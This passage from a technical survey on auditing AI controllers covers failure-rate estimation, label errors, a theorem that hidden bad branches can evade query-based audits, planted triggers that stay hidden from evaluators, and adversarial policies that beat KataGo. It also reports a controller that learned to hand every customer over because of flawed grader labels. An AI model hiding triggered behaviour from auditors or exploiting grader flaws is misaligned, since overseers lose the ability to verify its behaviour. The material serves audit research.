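V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × average action gap over the states π visits,

with earlier visits counting for more in the average. This is the *performance difference identity*. It also settles the two-state cycle in which the policy never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, every step there has an action gap of 0.1, and 0.1 × 10 gives the full value gap of 1.

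Suppose the dispatcher loses 3 minutes per decision in states that make up 0.01% of its decisions, and nothing elsewhere. The average action gap is 0.0001 × 3 = 0.0003 minutes. With γ = 0.99, the expected loss over a run is 100 times that, or 0.03 minutes (about two seconds). An auditor who instead used the 60% failure rate from the searched test set would get 0.6 × 3 × 100 = 180 minutes, which is 6,000 times too high.

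The average has to cover the states that the audited policy itself visits, because a policy that often steers into difficult states incurs the losses from its mistakes there more often. It also has to use action gaps, because averaging value gaps would count the loss from one bad decision many times.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing What to Observe*, used the version of the identity for runs of fixed length to audit models that read forms. The model sees a blurred overview and can enlarge only a few regions. In one task, a routing field shows which of two price tables holds the answer. With two reads left, it is best to read the routing field first, which guarantees a correct answer. With one read left, opening a table gives an expected accuracy of 75%, while reading the routing field gives only 50%.

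None of five openly available models made the right switch in any of 40 pairs of such cases. One chose the routing field in every test question. The models lost 12.5 to 15.6 percentage points of expected accuracy on the paired cases, but only 0.59 to 0.85 points on the other test states, where a wrong choice usually made little difference. A low average loss can therefore hide a fixed policy that does badly in particular states.

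Counting mistakes can overstate their effect on accuracy. Given the exact value of every option, GPT-4.1 made the best choice in all 96 states of one test, up from 48. Its expected accuracy rose by only 0.55 points because the options had been nearly equal. An audit of opening decisions alone can also miss most of the loss in a longer task. In one task with three reads, three models lost less than 1 point on the first read but 22 to 27 points on the next two.

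### Turning search results into a rate

An auditor can sometimes recover the rate in use from a targeted search. The method, *importance sampling*, gives each tested state the weight

w(s) = P(s) / q(s),

where P(s) is the probability of meeting s in use and q(s) is the probability that the search selects it. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of tests. If a search selects bad states 60% of the time and they make up 0.01% of use, each failure has an average weight of 1/6,000. The estimate is then 60% × 1/6,000 = 0.01%, as it should be.

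He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, search for robot failures in a way that allows them to estimate how often the policy fails in use. A neural network scores possible disturbances by risk, and the search favours those with high scores. But it makes a fixed share of its draws uniformly from all the candidates, so each has some chance of selection. Without those draws, the estimate would miss failures in any state the search could never select, however often they occurred in use.

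Very small selection probabilities can also distort the estimate. Suppose a state makes up 0.1% of use and the search selects it once in a million draws. Its weight is 1,000, so a single failure among 1,000 tests would by itself raise the estimated failure rate to 100%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) avoids such weights by mixing targeted draws with draws from the distribution in use. If 10% of the draws come from that distribution, q(s) is at least a tenth of P(s), so no weight can exceed 10.

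Test sets from hill climbing, genetic algorithms or an expert's list usually come without selection probabilities, so an auditor can't reweight them in this way. Even with those probabilities, the auditor needs a reliable estimate of P(s), from logs or from a model of how people will use the system.

### What a clean record proves

Drawing test runs directly from real use avoids the need for weights. If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is

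(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a policy fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 4.9%. An auditor who sees none in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 such runs.

The formula multiplies the same probability 300 times, which is correct only if each run tests a state drawn independently at random from those that arise in use. Suppose an expert instead picks 300 clear-cut states, and the dispatcher errs in every state that experts find hard to judge and in no others. It will pass all 300. If those hard states make up 5% of use, its chance of passing 300 random draws would be about one in five million.

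A search for failures that finds none in 300 attempts isn't necessarily stronger evidence than 300 random runs without a failure. Its chance of finding a failure depends on which states it tries, and usually nobody knows that chance. If an auditor draws 300 states independently from a fuzzer and the policy handles all of them correctly, the bound limits the share of states the policy mishandles among those the fuzzer generates, but not among those it meets in use.

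Repeated runs with the same objects can also look like stronger evidence than they are. A robot that succeeds 100 times with each of three objects has 300 successful runs, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested. With three objects, the same formula allows for the robot failing on up to 63% of unseen objects.

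In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to tell a language model when to ask the user a question, look something up or make a change. They tested it on 120 random divisions of the same 82 families of tasks. On a score that combines success, cost and serious errors, it beat the best fixed choice by 0.0092, with a standard error of 0.0016. That standard error understated the uncertainty because the divisions reused the same families. When the researchers resampled whole families, the uncertainty interval became about six times as wide and included zero. On 89 new families, the advantage was zero to four decimal places.

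### Small samples in robotics

Real robots are slow to test, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72%, according to the 95% intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For 20 out of 20, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the true rate. When a policy succeeds about half the time, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error at 30 percentage points for 10 runs and 10 points for 100.

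Comparing two policies takes even more runs. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. If a controller succeeds in 12 of 20 trials before a repair and 14 of 20 after it, the engineer has very little evidence that the repair worked.

Simulation can make up for some of the missing trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim for this purpose. It runs many tests in simulation, repeats a random selection of them on the real robot, and uses the repeated tests to correct the simulator's bias. If Yᵢ is the real score in test i and fᵢ the simulated one, the estimate with n paired tests and N further simulations is

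average of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n pairs + average of fᵢ over all n + N simulations.

If the policy's average score in all the simulations is 0.70, and the real robot scores 0.08 lower than the simulator on the paired tests, the estimate is 0.62. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for small samples and assumes nothing about the distribution of scores except that they lie between 0 and 1.

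Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm whose policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, to see how well it handled other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. The robot tried each object from five positions. It scored 0.5 for a successful grasp, 1 for completing the task, and other values below 1 for partial progress. The simulated score was an average over 100 starting positions close to the real ones.

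With 60 objects tested only on the real robot, the 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide on average. Adding simulated copies of those objects and 700 other simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. SureSim needed more than a quarter fewer real trials than real-only testing to reach an equally narrow interval. For a second policy, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects, it needed more than a fifth fewer.

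These savings depend on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. With the second policy's hardest starting position excluded, its correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The differences Yᵢ − fᵢ then varied more than the real scores did, so correcting the simulator added more noise than the simulations removed.

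The guarantee assumes that all the objects, including those tested only in simulation, are random draws from one population. In the experiments, the simulation-only objects came from a separate library. Badithela and colleagues removed types that had no counterpart among the real objects, but the two groups may still differ. If the policy scores 0.55 on the real objects, 0.60 on their simulated copies and 0.70 on the library objects, the correction is only −0.05. With 60 pairs and 700 library objects, the estimate is then about 0.64, well above the 0.55 scored on the real objects.

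SureSim is useful for estimating average performance, but an interval 0.16 wide can't reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

Snyder and colleagues save trials by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test after every run raises the risk of a false result, because the tester gets many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score of 1 and runs both policies once per round. It then multiplies the score by

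1 + ξ(new policy's result − old policy's result),

where results lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better, the score has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look after every round and stop at 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight such rounds in a row are enough.

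N-SCORE also accepts partial scores, which can distinguish a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, even though both have a success rate of zero. In tests on existing robot data, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods with a fixed number of runs. *AnyRank* (2026) extends this kind of testing to rankings of several policies. Both methods compare policies under the conditions of the test, so the tester still has to choose conditions that resemble real use.

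### When some of the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume correct labels. Suppose 2% of states are truly bad, and a labeller catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The table compares the results for 10,000 such states and for 10,000 states from a search in which 40% are bad.

| | Ordinary states | Searched states |
|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 200 | 4,000 |
| Bad states flagged | 160 | 3,200 |
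| Good states flagged | 490 | 300 |
| Share of flagged states that are bad | 25% | 91% |

The labeller correctly labels about 95% of good states, but only about a quarter of the ordinary states it flags are bad. Good states are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are bad states. A labeller that performs well on a searched test set may therefore be of little use for monitoring everyday operation.

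The labeller flags 6.5% of the ordinary states, more than three times the true rate. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%. But the correction is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the auditor assumes a rate of 6% instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 0.7%, and at 4% it rises to 3.3%.

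Checking every flagged state again helps if the second check makes independent errors. The second check would then keep 128 of the 160 bad states and about 25 of the 490 good ones, so 84% of the remaining flags would be correct. If a false alarm comes from something permanent, such as a missing sensor reading, the second check will repeat it. A labeller that relies on proofs raises no false alarms, so the share of states it flags is a lower bound on the true share of bad states.

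### Scores from runs that stop too early

Label errors can also all be in the same direction. *Agents' Last Doubt* reports an example from tests of its method on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The method copied the conversation at each decision point, forced one type of action, let the language model continue for a fixed number of turns, and then scored the truncated run.

The simulator's grader gave zero to any run that was cut short before the agent or the customer ended the conversation. Handing the customer over to a human ended the conversation immediately, so it was the only action that could score above zero. A controller trained on these labels chose the handover in all 6,771 test decisions.

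The controller had learned exactly what the labels rewarded, though the result looked as if it had learned nothing. The researchers concluded that the result was not evidence for or against their method. An auditor who used the same labels would have faulted a competent agent for continuing to help a customer. An auditor can easily spot this problem by recording how each run ended and comparing scores across endings.

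The researchers could have produced scores by marking the shortened runs as finished, but they rejected this as fabricating labels. They suggest either running each conversation to its natural end or giving partial credit for the changes the agent had made correctly by the cut-off.

The individual labels were unstable even in their main experiment, which did not have this problem. Each label came from a single run, and when they repeated the labelling three times with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The controller's average advantage on the original task families still stayed between 0.009 and 0.013. So an average over many noisy labels can be repeatable even when an auditor can't trust the label on any one state.

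### Labels that expire

Retraining a policy can make correct labels out of date. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the team's entry for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. The team had AI agents review recordings of earlier runs and note where the policy failed, then gave the notes to a second model that monitored the robot for signs of trouble. As training continued, the team had to trim the notes because the early failures had stopped occurring.

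Training data built from old failures also became less useful. The team restored the simulator to states where the policy had failed and had people steer the robot from there. On one task, adding these corrections raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.367, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suspect that such data helps mainly when a policy has had too little training, because their policy later closed most of the gap without it.

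Good records make expired labels easier to replace. Larchenko and colleagues stored the version of the policy with each run and saved the state of the simulated scene every 30 steps. With such records, an auditor can tell which policy a label describes, load the same state and run the new policy from it.

*BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to copy recorded movements, gives old failures less weight over time. At regular intervals during training, a separate simulator tests the policy on the whole library of movements and counts failures in each one-second segment. The method multiplies the old counts by 0.7 before adding new failures, so a failure loses about half its weight after two rounds and five-sixths after five. The tests run the deployment version of the policy under deployment conditions. Failures recorded during training would measure something else, because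 the training version acts with added noise in deliberately varied surroundings.

Fading counts are useful for deciding what to practise next, but they mix results from several versions of the policy. To report a failure rate for the current version, an auditor needs runs of that version alone. Similarly, 300 runs without a failure support a 1% limit on the failure rate only for the policy that produced them, so the auditor has to restart the count after retraining.

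A label can become outdated even if the policy doesn't change. The BEHAVIOR Challenge allowed robots twice the average length of a human demonstration in 2025, but only 1.5 times that length in 2026. A run that completed its task in 1.8 times the average length would therefore count as a success under the 2025 rule but a failure under the 2026 rule.

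## Why passing an audit cannot rule out hidden bad states

After 300 clean runs drawn from real use, an auditor can estimate that the failure rate is below about 1%, but the policy may still fail every time it meets some rarer state. To rule out such a state, the auditor has to search for it. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) works out how long that search can take when the policy's behaviour elsewhere doesn't indicate where to look.

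### One odd branch among many

In their example, every run starts at the same point and then enters one of M parallel branches with equal probability. At each step along a branch, the policy takes action 0 or action 1. Neither action affects what happens next, and every step earns a reward of 1.

There are M candidate policies. Policy i plays 1 everywhere on branch i and 0 on all other branches. The auditor knows this list, considers every candidate equally likely, and has to work out which one is running. In each query, the auditor names a state and learns exactly what the policy does there.

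Suppose the auditor makes n queries, with n smaller than M. A query returns 1 on the policy's own branch and 0 on any other. Until a 1 appears, the auditor only learns which branches to cross off, so choosing later queries in the light of earlier answers doesn't help. The chance that the n queries include the right branch is at most n/M. If they miss it, at least M − n equally likely candidates remain, and a guess is right with probability at most 1/(M − n). With n different branches, the chance of naming the right policy is therefore

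n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

Repeating a branch can only lower the auditor's chance of finding a hidden bad state. Picking queries at random cannot raise that chance above the limit either, because it amounts to choosing among fixed plans, and none of them can exceed the limit.

With M = 128 branches, ten queries give the auditor a success probability of at most 11/128, or 8.6%. To reach 90%, n + 1 must be at least 115.2, so the auditor needs 115 queries. With 1,024 branches, the auditor needs 921.

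"Exponentially" in the title means exponential in the number of bits needed to name the policy, which is 7 for 128 branches and 10 for 1,024. Each extra bit doubles the work. If each branch stands for a combination of yes-or-no conditions, 30 conditions give more than a billion branches.

### When each answer is noisy

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so a query returns only one sampled action. Let p₀ be the probabilities of the actions in a normal state and p₁ those in the odd state. The information in each sample, β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p₀ and p₁, which measures how well an average sample tells the two apart. Shihab and colleagues prove that distinguishing a policy with one odd state among M candidates from a policy with none takes a number of samples proportional to at least

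M/β.

The reason is that n samples spread over M states provide only about nβ/M of information about a typical candidate.

To get realistic values of β, Shihab and colleagues trained policies for a simulated robot in a maze and measured how much the policies' actions varied. They then shifted the action at one of 80 candidate places. For a shift of a fifth of the normal variation, β is 0.02 and M/β is 4,000 samples. A shift five times as large carries 25 times as much information, which reduces M/β to 160 samples. Their more conservative budgets for a method that scans all the places are 87,641 samples for the smaller shift and 3,506 for the larger one.

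The sample estimate M/β leaves out a constant factor, so it can be far too low when the odd behaviour is obvious. For the video game Breakout, the paper gives 278 samples for 1,000 candidate screens. Those samples can cover at most 278 screens, so an auditor would miss a randomly placed odd screen at least 72% of the time. The researchers inserted the odd behaviour themselves in both tasks, so these figures don't show that trained policies contain such behaviour.

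### Many policies can still be easy to audit

The theorem mainly requires that the candidates differ enough in overall behaviour that the auditor has to tell them apart, and that these differences show in few states. If at most b of the M policies do anything unusual in any one state, the auditor succeeds after n queries with probability at most (nb + 1)/M. With M = 128, raising b from 1 to 4 lowers the minimum number of queries for 90% success from 115 to 29.

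A large number of candidates does not by itself make the right one hard to identify. Shihab and colleagues give the counterexample of an 8 × 8 grid in which an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one. There are 3,432 shortest routes, all equally good. An auditor can identify the policy's route in 14 queries by asking what it does at the start, following its answer to the next square and asking again. The first answer alone eliminates half the routes, since half start by going right and half by going down.

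Trained controllers probably fall between the two examples. In the solid blocks of failures that Lin and colleagues mapped, finding one failure helps an auditor find those next to it, but the isolated failures are more like the odd branch.

### Making the odd branch costly

All M policies in the hidden-branch example are optimal, because every action earns the same reward. An audit based on value gaps would therefore correctly label none of their states as bad. The theorem as it stands is about recognising a policy's behaviour, and it applies to mistakes only if the odd action earns less reward than the alternatives.

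Suppose playing 1 loses a total of c in any run that takes the odd branch. Only one run in M takes it, so the average loss is c/M. With 128 branches and a loss of 64 minutes, that is half a minute per run. The theorem allows policies to fall short of the optimum by a small amount, so it still applies if half a minute is within that amount. The proof doesn't change, provided the rewards on one branch give no information about the others. An auditor who must find the mistake rather than guess where it is succeeds with probability n/M. If rewards fell gradually on the way to the bad branch, a guided search could find it much sooner.

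The average loss can be much larger if the bad branch is rare in tests and common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and then used by someone who drives in snow every day. Let ε be the share of tests with snow, δ the share of use with snow, and L the extra loss if the car can't handle it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A car that handles snow and one that doesn't look identical in every test without snow. Any estimate of the loss in use based on m random tests therefore has a worst-case average error of at least

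(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If snow appears in one in 10,000 tests but in a fifth of use, and L is 1, then the error after 1,000 tests is at least 0.045. The true loss from snow is either 0 or 0.2.

This bound applies to an auditor who does not choose the tests. An auditor who suspects that snow triggers bad behaviour can test in snow. For auditors who choose their own tests, Srivastava's bound falls to (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers. To show that a trigger can stay hidden from such an auditor and still be common in use, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic secret that the auditor lacks. This assumption fits a planted trigger better than one that arose by accident in training.

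### How an amateur's strategy beat a superhuman Go program

The game of Go provides an example with a real policy. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Like Leela Chess Zero, it combines a neural network with a search. Researchers measure the size of the search in *visits* per move.

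In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

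The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But a newly trained attacker learned the *cyclic attack*, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

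The attacker loses to amateurs, so KataGo's losses were clearly avoidable. A Go expert on the team also learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with a ring already on the board. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After further training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

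In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first of these two, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how attackers trained against each defended network performed.

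| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both attacks in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
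| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift attack*, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer describes the flaw as a blind spot two or three moves deep. The rule almost never matters, and changing it doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions. More search makes the attack much less effective.

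The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But the next network lost 56% of games to a newly trained attacker at the same number of visits, even though that network's training included positions from the previous attacks. A win rate shows how well one attacker did, so an auditor can't use it to measure the weaknesses that remain.

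Training away one weakness probably didn't create the next. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from later rounds also beat earlier versions of KataGo, so the weaknesses they used were mostly there already. KataGo's developer points out that an enormous number of fights around a ring are possible, differing in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and much else. Once an attacker finds one type of fight it can win, its training does little to make it find others.

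This resembles the hidden branches, but the Go experiments don't confirm the theorem. The attackers could improve gradually by playing against weaker versions first, whereas an auditor who tries a wrong branch gets no clue about the right one. Finding every weakness was difficult, but finding one was feasible. The attack on the nine-round defence used 26% as much computation as training the defended network.

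A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that KataGo had learned a simple local method for judging whether groups were safe. According to the commenter, this method works in over 99.9% of cases, and rings were too rare in training to correct it. The transformer's defeats are evidence against blaming convolutional networks alone, but they are consistent with a shortage of training examples.

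Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two kinds of network and reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The measurement used 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, so it is weak evidence of how the mixed network would perform against a new attacker trained to beat it.

Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this approach in another two-player game. Nearly all the resulting policies were harder to exploit than one trained without such opponents, but a newly trained exploiter still beat each of them more than half the time.

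KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first ones joined the main training run in August 2026, and a transformer is now its highest-rated network. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't show how that transformer would do against an opponent trained to exploit it.

### Looking inside the network

The hidden-branch theorem applies to auditors who can only query the policy for its actions. An auditor with access to the network's weights may be able to recognise a weakness without encountering the state that triggers it.

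Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two almost identical positions, one with a ring and one where a single stone broke the ring. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This helps explain a known weakness, but the researchers knew which two positions to compare only because an attacker had already found it.

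Srivastava calculates what a *probe*, a detector that reads a network's internal activity, could guarantee. Let q be its catch rate minus its false alarm rate, t the acceptable error in the estimated loss, and η the acceptable chance of exceeding that error. It is enough to have

18/(q²t²) × ln(12/η)

samples. A probe that catches 90% of triggers and raises false alarms on 10% of other inputs has q = 0.8. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, it needs about 62,000 samples, however rare the trigger was in earlier tests.

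The auditor has to know the probe's error rates, which is difficult without examples of the trigger. The guarantee also requires samples from real use. If the auditor can see the loss in each of those samples, averaging the loss over about 740 of them gives the same accuracy. The probe is therefore mainly useful when the harm doesn't show in the results.

### Proving a limited property

If a verifier can prove from the weights that a policy plays 0 on every branch, the auditor doesn't need to query any of them. The proof covers rare states as fully as common ones, which no amount of sampling can do.

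To prove that a policy satisfies a property, someone must first write the property down, and the proof covers only the states and the model of the environment that the property describes. The proof may also take too much computation, as it did for some of Chaudhary and colleagues' rules for Pensieve.

The rule against early passing shows the value and limits of a guaranteed property. It made the first attack on KataGo impossible, whatever the opponent did. But the cyclic attack worked without KataGo breaking that rule. A broader property, such as "never lose a game that could have been won", is far harder to state as a condition on individual moves, let alone prove.

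### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit hidden behaviour is to train the policy to act like one that people already trust. Shihab and colleagues subtract a penalty λD from the policy's value, where D is the share of its behaviour that differs from the trusted policy's, measured over states and actions. Suppose the trusted policy is optimal and the trained policy scores within α of it:

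V^π − λD ≥ V* − α.

Since V^π can't exceed V*, λD can be at most α, so D ≤ α/λ.

In a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes and α = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.02 leaves 16 acceptable routes, and λ = 0.1 leaves only the trusted one. But a policy with a small D can still make a serious mistake. With 128 branches, a policy that misbehaves on one branch differs from a policy that always plays 0 in only about 0.5% of its behaviour, so it would pass an audit with a limit of 1%.

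The guarantee also requires a trusted policy that is already optimal, which is hard to obtain in tasks where nobody knows the best action. Someone must also check that training achieved the required score, and if they check by sampling runs, they may miss the same rare branch.

### Watching the controller in use

Monitoring a controller in use avoids the mismatch between test and use, because the monitor observes every state that arises. If it can detect a bad action before the controller carries it out and a safe alternative is available, it can prevent the loss even on an untested branch. REGUARD's runtime rules work this way for patterns found in earlier searches. A monitor that detects only bad results cannot prevent the first failure.

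Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the controller while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. This could help against an attacker who needs many attempts, but not against one who has already developed a strategy on a private copy of the controller.

In Go, a drop in the controller's own confidence usually came too late to serve as a warning. For most of the games it lost to the cyclic attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the attacker captured the ring. A separate monitor that detected rings could have warned earlier, but it would have missed the gift attack.
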